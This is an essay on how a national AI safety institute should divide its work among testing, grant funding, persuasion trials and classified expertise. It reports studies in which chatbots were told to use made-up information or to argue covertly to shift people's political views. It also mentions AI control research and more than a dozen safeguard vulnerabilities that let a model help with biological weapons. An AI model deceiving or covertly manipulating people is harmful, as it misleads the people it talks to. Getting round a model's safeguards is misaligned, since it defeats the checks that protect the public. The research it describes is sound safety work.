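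The committee praised AISI's expertise in both testing and research, and did not ask it to give up research. It wanted to protect the institute's cooperation with companies and its ability to attract talented staff. It has reportedly also called for a regulator separate from AISI. Britain already has many regulators that deal with some harms from AI, but no single body coordinates them, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found in September. For the US, the campaign group ControlAI has instead proposed making the national institute itself an independent regulatory agency.

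A separate regulator could strengthen or weaken the case for testing at AISI, depending on who does the tests. If the regulator employed its own testers, with legal powers to obtain models and inspect companies, AISI could hand over most routine testing and spend its time on research. But the regulator would be looking for the same few people on government pay, and many of its first recruits would probably come from AISI. It would also be expensive. The Ada Lovelace Institute estimated that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, well above AISI's regular budget of £66 million.

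Alternatively, the regulator could make the decisions and rely on AISI for the tests. This would avoid building a second laboratory, but it would change how AISI works. A developer that stood to lose billions from a decision would challenge the evidence for it, so AISI would need fixed, well-documented procedures, and its testers would have less freedom to follow up odd results. Developers might also become more guarded. In aviation, Britain has one body that investigates accidents without assigning blame and another that regulates airlines, partly so that people will speak openly to the investigators. A company engineer who now tells AISI about a weakness expects help fixing it, but might consult a lawyer first if AISI's findings went straight to a regulator.

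Under this second arrangement, testing would also become a legal duty with deadlines but research would not, so managers would move people from research to testing when several models arrived at once. A government that chose this arrangement and still wanted research from AISI would have to set aside staff whom the regulator could not call on.

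## The case for funding and convening research done by others

A government that can't hire enough technical staff can still pay people elsewhere to do research. On the third view, an institute can contribute most this way. The state has public money, enough standing to lead a joint effort, and the power to bring rival companies and foreign governments together. Universities and nonprofits have most of the researchers, and they are freer to pursue ideas that a minister would struggle to defend.

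The case for funding outside research is most convincing for people who would never join the civil service. AISI funds a project on designing incentives for AI systems by Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues, economists who study how rules and information shape behaviour. Neither man is likely to give up a named professorship for a job in London that pays at most £145,000, but a grant can buy part of their time.

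Grants also let a government back many strategies at once. Irving complained that companies try a fairly small range of them, and OpenAI seems to agree. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research there, says in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that the hardest problems need independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches.

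### The Alignment Project

Glaese was explaining why OpenAI had put money into the Alignment Project, AISI's largest grant fund. The fund pays for research on alignment and on control, which means preventing AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they try to. AISI launched it in July 2025 with just over £15 million. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first winners in February 2026. By then, new backers had raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

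The Canadian and Australian safety institutes also support the fund, as do Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, two British public research funders and several philanthropic and venture funds. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. But the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency that funds high-risk research, had already announced £59 million for one programme, Safeguarded AI. The British state has money for this work, but it can distribute that money through bodies other than AISI.

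The AI Security Institute (AISI) drew up the list of topics, and its staff explain in *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* that they deliberately chose areas they think the AI safety community underrates. They arranged the list by discipline so that an economist or a cognitive scientist with no background in alignment could go straight to the relevant questions. Applicants could also propose topics that were not on the list.

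The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* explains the selection process. Applicants first described their problem and approach in at most 500 words and gave a short account of the budget. Researchers called "research sponsors" then judged whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and useful in practice, and whether the team could deliver it. Proposals had to meet all of these criteria. Each shortlisted team spent three or four weeks improving its proposal with a sponsor's help. A separate panel then assessed the improved proposals without the sponsors, because AISI did not want sponsors to argue for proposals they had helped write.

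AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. In one funded project, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a version of the procedure that adjusts a model during training. Its results should follow a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what kind of model the training will produce. In another, the statistician Bei Jiang in Alberta is adapting methods for estimating very rare events to AI failures that ordinary tests would almost never catch.

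One drawback of the coalition is that OpenAI and Anthropic are helping to pay for research into problems with their own products. The rules allow every funder to score applications by its own criteria, and AISI did not specify in the guidance how much weight those scores would carry. A developer could, in principle, favour research that suits its existing methods. Having a public body run the competition probably reduces this risk, and some academics may be more willing to take OpenAI's money through a government-led fund.

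It is too early to judge the research itself. The recommended length for projects is 6 to 24 months, so one that began in March 2026 could run until the spring of 2028. So far the Alignment Project has shown that AISI can attract money and applicants, which is good evidence of its power to convene but little evidence of whether the grants will produce useful results.

There is also some doubt about whether the fund will run a second round. In February, both AISI and the government promised one for that summer. AISI later announced on the website of *The Alignment Project* that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. The fund is trying to draw in people from other fields, and a physicist who spends a year on alignment has little reason to stay if there may be no second grant.

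The terms also limit the freedom that makes universities attractive. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), recipients usually get their money monthly in arrears, after reporting on agreed milestones. The recommended length for projects that the institute funds directly is four to six months. That is long enough to answer a well-defined question, but a researcher who needs three years to find out whether an idea works would need funding from elsewhere.

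### AISI's smaller grants and the Canadian programme

AISI's first grant scheme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, funded research on how to protect hospitals, courts, workplaces and other parts of society that are starting to use AI. According to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, two established public funders ran most of the selection. More than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and AISI chose 20. Each received up to £200,000, so the grants totalled at most £4 million.

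The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025, offering £5 million in grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for work on problems such as cyber-attacks and the misuse of AI. In *Grants*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) asks for research that would not happen without the money. This is the right condition, since a grant for work that a university would have done anyway achieves very little, but it is hard to enforce because every applicant has a reason to claim to meet it.

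Canada has handed more of the work to others. Its government gave C$27 million of the C$50 million it had set aside for AI safety to the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity that organises and funds research. Two academics co-direct CIFAR's independent programme, while the National Research Council does government-directed research on priorities such as cybersecurity. Davidson (2026), in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*, reports that CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects in 2025. Ten projects received one-year grants of C$100,000 each. The other two were networks that received C$700,000 each, one working on AI's bias against dialects and the other on fake evidence in court.

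A government that delegates in this way also gives up much of its say over what gets studied. Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, reported that the CIFAR programme would start with known current and emerging risks and leave aside the longer-term possibility that AI much smarter than people could threaten humanity's survival. That may have been sensible for Canada, but a government mainly worried about losing control of AI would have wanted different priorities.

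CIFAR has since moved closer to AISI's concerns by joining the Alignment Project. Four Canadian projects, including Jiang's, will each receive C$165,000 for a year and possibly for a second (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). This is probably the best example of what convening can do, because AISI wrote the research questions and another country is funding some of the work to answer them.

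### What £27 million would buy inside AISI

If the 60 winners shared all £27 million, the average award was £450,000. The true average may be somewhat lower, because AISI described the £27 million in February as the total available and only later as the amount awarded.

This can be compared with hiring a researcher in the middle of the pay scale in *Misuse Red Team*, an AI Security Institute (AISI) job advertisement from September 2026. The salary is about £110,000, of which £61,620 is base pay, and AISI contributes a further 28.97% of base pay to a pension. The table also includes employer's national insurance (a payroll tax), assumed to be 15% of salary above £5,000, and other overheads, such as offices and support staff, guessed to be half the salary.

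| Yearly cost of one researcher | £ |
|---|---|
| Salary | 110,000 |
| Pension contribution | 17,851 |
| National insurance | 15,750 |
| Other overheads | 55,000 |
| Total | 198,601 |

At this price, £27 million would pay for about 135 researcher-years, or 45 people for three years. The average award would pay for a little over two researcher-years. The £27 million would pay for about 214 researcher-years if AISI hired only at the most junior level, and about 104 if it hired only at the top of the scale.

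These figures leave out computing power, which is expensive. AISI's whole budget of £66 million, divided among 100 technical staff, comes to £660,000 each. At that rate, the same £27 million would pay for about 41 researcher-years. That estimate is too low, because the budget covers many things an extra researcher wouldn't need and AISI has more than 100 technical staff. The true number is probably between 41 and 135.

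Even the low figure would be a large addition to AISI. But AISI could not simply have spent the money on staff. Presumably neither OpenAI, which gave £5.6 million, nor CIFAR would have contributed money to pay civil servants. AISI would also have had to find dozens of good researchers willing to accept its salaries. The grants therefore displace much less in-house research than the figures imply, though they do take up its current researchers' time.

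### Why a funder may need its own researchers

A funder could save its researchers' time by letting outsiders run everything, as Canada largely does, but somebody would still have to work out which questions to ask. A good mathematician who has never thought about AI needs a more specific problem than how to make it safe.

The alignment team at the AI Security Institute planned to outline the arguments developers would need to make to show that their systems are safe, leaving gaps where nobody yet has the evidence. The team would then turn each gap into a well-defined problem in an existing field and pay experts in that field to work on it. It began with debate, a training method in which AI systems argue under rules meant to make honesty the winning strategy. One gap was how to find the situations in which a trained model would behave badly. Specialists in the inner workings of neural networks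 can study that without knowing much about debate.

The team thought there were enough problems of this kind to occupy ten times as many theorists as were then working on alignment. If so, a few people who are good at posing problems could keep many outside researchers busy, which is a much better use of scarce staff than having them try to solve everything themselves. But the people posing the problems probably have to do some alignment research of their own to know which gaps matter.

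Funders also need people who can tell a promising proposal from a merely fashionable one. Outside reviewers can do some of this, as they did for the systemic safety grants, but alignment is a small field and many of the best judges also want funding. For example, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, and LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, won funding from the project. This isn't necessarily improper, because the advisers guide the fund's direction while separate panels assess applications, and AISI's rules require assessors to consider conflicts of interest. But a funder with its own experts depends less on people who have a stake in the outcome.

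In-house experts also favour some approaches over others. AISI acknowledges that its list of topics is most detailed in areas where its own teams and collaborators have worked, and that many of the alignment questions therefore concern debate and related methods. If debate turns out not to work, the people running a fund designed by AISI's researchers may be slow to notice.

### Cavanaugh and Camilleri's alternative

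Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, warn AISI against becoming a research funder. They wrote in November, after the White House had interrupted AISI's access to new models for 17 days, and concluded that AISI could no longer take early access for granted and needed other ways to be useful. They consider AISI's technical staff its most critical asset, and think AISI would overstretch those staff by taking on work where it adds nothing unique.

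Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather have AISI support Britain's AI assurance industry, the firms that check AI systems for others. Inspect, AISI's free testing software, could become the industry's standard tool, which would make such firms cheaper to start. AISI could also help set the requirements for firms that check AI in critical infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service could certify the firms that meet them. They admit that this would go beyond AISI's current remit and would need a political decision.

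They also propose that AISI become a hub for research on underdeveloped subjects. One is verification, which broadly means finding ways to check whether companies or countries are doing what they say they are with AI. Another is what they call agentic trust infrastructure, the ability to identify AI agents and trace their actions. AISI would work on one or more of these subjects with ARIA, helping to set research priorities and lending its technical teams.

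The Alignment Project seems to need a manageable amount of staff time at its present size, though the warning about overstretch is reasonable. If AISI's researchers spent half an hour on each of 800 initial applications, three days helping each of the 101 shortlisted teams, and two hours a month on each of the 60 projects, the first year would take about two and a half years of one person's work. That is not much across more than 100 technical staff. But if a team of ten did all of it, they would lose a quarter of their year, and they would probably be the same people AISI needs to pose the problems.

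Lending staff to ARIA would also take up their time, but AISI would save time mainly by leaving budgets, contracts and milestone reports to an agency that already handles them for larger programmes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri are closer to the third view than their warning suggests, because outside researchers could still do much of the work with public money and AISI would still help to choose the questions. But AISI would lose the final say. If ARIA preferred different questions, AISI's researchers could object, but they would have no budget to fund work on their own.

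## Whether large trials with human participants need a state

AISI ran its largest experiment itself, with several universities. It was a randomised trial, in which researchers assign people to different conditions by chance so that they can attribute any later difference between the groups to the conditions. Supporters of a state laboratory can cite it as research that few other bodies could do. AISI's smaller grants are capped at £200,000, which would probably not have paid for the participants.

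A state body might be specially suited to such trials because it has more money, finds participants more easily, can get ethical approval for studies that others could not run, can use models from several companies, or has no stake in the result. AISI could have any of these advantages without being the only organisation that has it.

### AISI's study of political persuasion

AISI's largest trial, published in *Science*, tested what makes an AI model good at changing people's political opinions. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models that tried to change their mind, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and covered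 707 political positions, balanced between left and right. On average, the models moved participants' ratings by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

The researchers varied several things at once. Training the largest models took more than 10,000 times as much computing power as training the smallest. Each model argued in one of eight styles, such as telling stories, appealing to the participant's moral values or giving plenty of facts. Some models also received personal information, such as the participant's age, party and reasons for their opinion. The researchers also trained a separate model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would shift someone's opinion most, and had it choose from at least 12 possible replies at each turn.

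| What the researchers changed | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Choosing the reply likely to persuade most (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to give facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

Personalisation, which had worried many people, mattered least. More troublingly, the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The most persuasive setups moved people's views by 15.9 points, and about 30% of the factual claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. A month later, people who had talked to GPT-4o still showed roughly two-fifths of the original effect.

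AISI's contribution is hard to separate from its partners'. Five of the ten authors had posts at AISI, and two of them also worked at Oxford. Academics from the London School of Economics, Stanford and MIT helped to design the experiments. AISI staff did much of the engineering, including training and hosting the models, with some help from the universities. The government's science department provided funding, and the team used Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer run by the University of Bristol. Both sides therefore contributed ideas, but the state seems to have supplied most of the money, engineers and computing power.

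### AI against expert persuaders

AISI and its partners next tested whether AI could persuade better than skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations. Participants talked to a person or to one of six models from four companies, without being told which.

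The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average donation by 21p compared with a chat about something else, while talking to a canvasser raised it by 7p.

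AI probably won by giving people more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours with a coaching tool.

These effects had mostly worn off when the researchers asked the participants again in September 2026, in most cases ten months after the conversation. AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations had disappeared. The follow-up is unusually long for this kind of research, and without it the results would look much more alarming.

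### Why small effects need so many people

The tiny effect of personalisation shows why the *Science* study had to be so big. With two groups of equal size, the number of people in each group should be about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the true difference were zero, the trial would have a 5% chance of wrongly detecting one. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d. For a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.0025, or about 6,300 people per group. A trial comparing eight styles of argument at this precision would need about 50,000 people.

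Because the formula squares d, halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. Suppose answers on the 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is a guess. The personalisation effect of 0.43 points is then about 0.017 standard deviations, and each group needs about 53,000 people. Researchers can lower this number by asking people's opinions beforehand, as AISI did. If the earlier and later answers correlate at 0.8, the number falls by 64%, to about 19,000 per group. Even then, a trial with 10,000 people in total would miss the effect about 70% of the time.

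Most questions about AI can be answered with much less precision than this. If AI improved beginners' performance on a dangerous task by half a standard deviation, a trial would need only about 63 people per group to detect it. An effect as small as 0.43 points matters only if a campaign can get millions of people into long political conversations with a chatbot, and nobody has shown that this is easy.

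### Comparable trials without a state institute

University researchers have now tested persuasion in a more realistic setting. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

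Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these are shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.12 standard deviations or more. Adjusting for earlier opinions would help, but probably not enough to distinguish 0.034 from zero. But the trial was large enough to show that quiet persuasion worked far less well than open persuasion.

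Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through a political argument. Hackenburg and colleagues had raised the same doubt about their own results in *Science*. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is still no evidence of AI persuading people on a large scale outside studies. So governments may have learned more about the everyday risk from a trial with 3,160 people than from one with 77,000, because the smaller trial came closer to how people use chatbots.

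Universities can also run persuasion trials like AISI's. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people. The Yale team had a grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. The team also checked one of AISI's findings, using AISI's own instruction to argue with facts. The instruction reduced GPT-4.1's persuasive effect from 17 percentage points to about 13, which suggests that AISI's result does not hold for every model.

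Other researchers have also run trials on sensitive topics. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), from several universities and the nonprofit FAR.AI, had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. They found that the models could shift belief substantially in either direction. *Nature* published a university study of chatbots and voters on the same day that the *Science* study appeared, and David Rand worked on both, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that more than 2,000 Americans took part in the *Nature* experiment, and that a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The researchers repeated the experiment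 during elections in Canada and Poland.

A developer ran the most ambitious of these trials outside a laboratory. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Half the classes used Gemini's tutoring feature in about half of their lessons for eight weeks, and their results improved by 0.258 standard deviations compared with the other classes. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) describes a trial across 12 schools that the education ministry's support made possible.

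This trial was less precise than its number of pupils suggests. The researchers assigned whole classes to use Gemini or not, and pupils in the same class share a teacher and tend to do well or badly together. The reported p-value of 0.029 implies that the trial was roughly as precise as one that assigned 290 pupils individually.

| Trial | Who ran it | Size and length | Models | Stake in the result |
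|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, in *Science* | AISI and several universities | 76,977 people; conversations averaging 9 minutes | 19, both open and commercial | No product to sell, but alarming results may bring AISI more work |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, on experts | AISI and several universities | 6,923 people; conversations of about 10 to 14 minutes | Six, from four companies | As above |
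| Velez and colleagues | University researchers | 3,160 people; eight weeks | A custom-built chatbot | None apparent |
| Chen and colleagues | Yale | 19,145 people; one conversation each | Seven, from four companies | None apparent |
| Google and Fab AI | A developer and an outside evaluator | 1,763 pupils; eight weeks | Google's Gemini | Google makes Gemini |

### What the state adds

A large research grant could cover a study the size of the one in *Science*. In the trial with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues paid the people being persuaded about £12 an hour. If each of the 76,977 participants in the *Science* study spent 20 minutes on it at that rate, their pay came to about £308,000. Fees, computing and salaries would add a good deal to this, but the total would still be within the range of a large grant. AISI's advantage is probably speed. It began the trial with experts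 five months after finishing the previous one, and a university team might have spent those months applying for funds.

AISI has no special advantage in recruitment when it uses Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The Yale team used it too. In the trial with experts, AISI and its partners recruited as many participants as the site, their schedule and their budget allowed, so they may have faced the same limits as any other team.

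A state can more easily reach people through schools, hospitals and government offices. Fab AI's *Evaluating the impact of Gemini Guided Learning on mathematics achievement* lists Sierra Leone's education ministry as a collaborator, and a trial in state schools would have been very difficult without it. But Google did not need an AI safety institute for this, because the ministry could provide access to the schools.

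Ethical approval also came largely from universities. Committees at Oxford and MIT approved the *Science* study alongside AISI's own board, and Yale's committee exempted the study by Chen and colleagues from full review. Universities can get ethical review wrong. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines an experiment, since discontinued, in which University of Zurich researchers had AI agents argue with Reddit users who did not know they were talking to machines. This is a reason to improve review everywhere, but it doesn't show that a government would judge such cases better.

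The persuasion trials didn't depend on privileged access to models. AISI mostly used commercial models as their makers supplied them, and the Yale team also compared models from four companies. A reader may reasonably wonder whether Google would have publicised a disappointing result from Sierra Leone as widely, even though it registered the trial in advance. That is a reason to use an independent body, such as Yale, because a university usually has no product to protect.

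None of the five advantages was therefore unique to the state in AISI's published persuasion trials. AISI's main strength was that it already had money, engineers and computing power in one place. Without AISI, academics would probably have run a smaller version of the *Science* study, since several were already doing similar work. They would have learned that conversation and facts persuade people, but perhaps not that personalisation has a small effect. It is less certain that anyone would have run the trial with experts. A university could have hired the same debaters and canvassers, but someone would have had to build a system for matching people live and pay canvassers £140 an hour. Even without AISI, I expect someone would have studied both subjects before long.

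### Smaller trials that may need a state more

There is a stronger case for the state to run uplift studies, which compare how well people do a risky or skilled task with and without AI. The AI Security Institute planned to give people with little hacking experience a range of cyber tasks, letting some use AI models and others only the internet. It also planned a study of crime with the same design, in which subject experts would write the marking scheme.

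The UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* describes a much less sensitive study, a pilot published in February 2026 with the government's Future of Work Unit that measured how much AI raises workers' productivity on common tasks. A business school could run that study, though a government unit may find it easier to turn the results into policy.

A business school would have far more trouble asking volunteers to plan a fraud. Its ethics committee might refuse, its lawyers would worry, and a detailed account of what worked could help criminals. AISI's contacts in the Home Office and the police could help it choose realistic tasks and decide which results are safe to publish. A developer could run such a trial on its own model, but it would have an interest in finding that the model didn't help the volunteers.

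These studies could also be fairly small, because a few hundred people would usually be enough to detect an effect that would worry a minister. The state's advantage is therefore greatest in sensitive trials, largely regardless of their size.

### Whether a government should study how to sway its citizens

Persuasion trials are a small part of AISI's work, but they raise a problem that its other research mostly doesn't. Governments want citizens to agree with them, and a body that answers to ministers and learns how to change political opinions could help them win that agreement. The worry has grown since AISI moved to the Prime Minister's department.

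The details of the *Science* study lend this objection some support. The researchers built a tool that picks the most persuasive reply, and it raised the effect of a small open model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9. In one condition, they told a model to use made-up information. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. By that standard, a government institute had an AI model try to manipulate members of the public about politics in that condition.

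There was good reason to test whether made-up information would make the model more persuasive, and reassuringly it did not. The participants had agreed to take part in a study that might involve talking to AI, and the researchers debriefed them afterwards. Because the study used a mix of left-wing and right-wing positions, it did not push the public as a whole in one direction. These are real protections, but a participant who agrees to talk to a chatbot may not expect the government's chatbot to give them made-up information.

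Publishing the results helps people defend themselves against AI persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a later trial that used 60 political positions on which AI had proved persuasive, taken from AISI's published list. The chatbot persuaded people less when the researchers told them it was meant to persuade them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a little education about AI also helps. A government that wanted to misuse AISI's findings could have used Yale's just as well, so AISI's papers probably add little to its power.

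The unpublished data are a bigger concern. AISI does not share most transcripts, partly because they contain personal details and partly because someone could use them to train more persuasive models. That is sensible, but it leaves a state body with unusually good training data for political persuasion. AISI's policy forbids sharing the transcripts with third parties, and it isn't clear whether other parts of the government count as third parties. Parliament could settle this by barring any use of the data for government communications, and an outside committee could check that AISI complies.

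Even with such a rule, a government would be badly placed to run some trials. Velez and colleagues had a chatbot argue covertly with its users for eight weeks, and their results are valuable because the users behaved naturally. If AISI had done the same to British voters, a newspaper could truthfully have reported that the Prime Minister's department was secretly trying to change people's opinions on economic policy. The damage to trust in AISI could easily outweigh what it learned. For covert trials, a government would do better to fund university researchers and leave the design and data to them.

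## Whether classified expertise gives a state body an edge

A realistic trial of AI-assisted fraud or hacking depends on knowing what criminals do, and the police and intelligence agencies keep much of that knowledge secret. DSIT's boldest claim for the institute, that only governments can test AI for national security risks, depends on this secret knowledge. In October 2024, the AI Security Institute made a milder claim, that state-backed testers have a "unique capability" to build national security information into their tests.

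The state has information that companies lack, but it may not need an AI institute to use that information, since an intelligence agency can also advise a developer directly.

### How secret knowledge gets into a test

Officials who study real attacks can describe how attackers work, including which steps they find easy and where they usually fail. Researchers turn this into tasks for a model and a marking scheme for its answers. They take the model's results back to the officials, who can judge whether the model would change what an attacker can do.

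A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a fraud has five stages, and criminals succeed at the fourth only 10% of the time and at each of the others 90% of the time, so about 7% of attempts succeed overall. Model A does every stage perfectly except the fourth, where it is no help, while Model B does the fourth perfectly but is no help with the rest.

| | Test score if all stages count equally | Criminals' success rate |
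|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 7% |
| Model A | 80% | 10% |
| Model B | 20% | 66% |

A tester who didn't know about the fourth stage would call A the more dangerous model, although B would help criminals far more. The police could correct this mistake in one sentence. Experts who have seen real cases can also tell a workable answer from one that only sounds right, which is useful when marking language models' answers because the models are good at writing plausible text.

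The AI Security Institute (AISI) roughly follows this pattern in its cyber tests. According to its May 2025 research agenda, it chooses scenarios that could cause serious harm, then lists the skills a model would need for each. It had built more than 80 automated tests of these skills, with the hardest tasks requiring roughly the ability of a cybersecurity expert. Automated tests often miss the limit of what a model can do, so teams of cyber and AI specialists also work with the model by hand to find out how far it can get and how little human help it needs.

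Officials are probably hardest to replace in the last step, relating a test score to real-world risk. A good programmer can write a difficult hacking task but may not know whether a hostile state already has plenty of people who can do it.

### What AISI's partners contribute

For cyber tests, AISI's main partner is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that helps organisations defend themselves. The NCSC and the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership of government, universities and companies, both help identify the scenarios. The NCSC also works with AISI on safeguards. The Home Office, which is responsible for policing and counter-terrorism, helps AISI work out how criminals might plausibly use AI to harm people in Britain.

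AISI also names the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory as a partner, but its public agenda lists no specific contribution from the laboratory. The laboratory has long studied defences against chemical and biological weapons, so it may well help most with work that AISI does not publish.

Some of this help doesn't involve secrets. In September 2025, AISI and the NCSC published joint work on whether the usual way of reporting flaws to software makers could also work for flaws in AI safeguards. The NCSC has a lot of experience with this kind of reporting, and so do many private security firms.

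National institutes have specific national security information that frontier developers do not, according to an article from the think tank CEPA. The article also includes a quote from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who called outside testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem". The claim about security information is plausible, but it is the writer's and not Clark's, so it shouldn't count as a developer conceding the point.

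The advantage is also likely to vary by subject. Private security firms see many cyber-attacks while protecting their clients, and Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes how the company builds hacking tests for AI from real attack patterns. No private firm has comparable experience of nuclear weapons. If classified expertise gives the state a large edge anywhere, it should be in nuclear, chemical and biological risks, where the people who know most work for governments and usually can't discuss what they know.

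### When developers go straight to the agencies

Even for nuclear weapons, a developer has used the state's expertise without going through a safety institute. In 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The agency's staff tested Claude models in a top-secret environment. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that the two had built a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, with 96% accuracy in preliminary tests. OpenAI announced a partnership with Los Alamos National Laboratory in July 2024 to study how its models might help people with biology experiments.

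The nuclear case counts against DSIT's claim. The agency could give Anthropic a list of warning signs that the company's engineers were allowed to see, without explaining how to build a bomb, and Anthropic could do the engineering. Much useful expertise may be like this, or like the single sentence about the fourth stage of the fraud. If so, an agency can share it without revealing the underlying secrets.

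An institute is still useful as an intermediary between developers and agencies. If five developers each made arrangements with four agencies, the agencies would have to manage 20 relationships, each with its own vetting and legal agreements. With an institute in the middle, there would be nine. Agencies also have few people who understand both the threat and AI, and an institute would save them from explaining the same thing to each developer.

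Direct arrangements also depend on the developer asking for help. Anthropic invited the nuclear agency in, but a company less worried about the subject, or more worried about what the agency might find, could choose not to. AISI also needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased model, but not to test an open-weight one. A Chinese developer seems very unlikely to ask the NCSC for a cyber evaluation, but in July 2026 AISI and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability.

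An intelligence agency could also download Kimi K3, and the US now has its own classified process for assessing models. So the advantage of secret knowledge belongs to the state as a whole. AISI gives the agencies skill with AI. People who understand a threat very well may still be poor at eliciting a model's full capabilities, and would then tell ministers that the model is safer than it is. An institute can also work in public, which intelligence agencies rarely do willingly.

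Britain has a further reason not to leave the job to American agencies and companies. Its ministers can't rely on classified American assessments that Washington may decide not to share. That is a case for having some British testers with access to secrets, though not necessarily many.

### What secrecy costs

AISI leaves the details of its dual-use science work out of its public agenda. This is understandable, since a good test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon might itself be useful to someone who wanted one. But it also makes AISI's work hardest for outsiders to check in the area where the state should have the biggest advantage.

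An outside check by the Yale team found that AISI's persuasion instruction backfired with GPT-4.1. The team could discover this only because AISI had published the instruction. If AISI has made a similar mistake in a secret biology test, only the few people who have seen the test can find it, and many of them probably helped to write it.

According to CEPA, AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in 2025. Each would have let users develop biological weapons, CEPA says, and OpenAI fixed them all. Outside experts can understand and often repeat a method for getting around a model's safeguards, but readers have to take on trust how much the model's answers would then have helped someone make a weapon. Without knowing that, they can't tell whether AISI prevented a serious danger or a minor one.

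The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) keeps only some of its chemistry and biology work secret. Its first public report on trends in frontier AI drew on two years of tests that included both fields, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In October 2026, AISI published two biological studies on the same day. One tested whether removing dangerous material from the training data of protein models that anyone can download makes them safer. The filtering worked without doing much damage to the models' other abilities, but further training might undo it. The other tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to such tools will protect people less than their makers hope.

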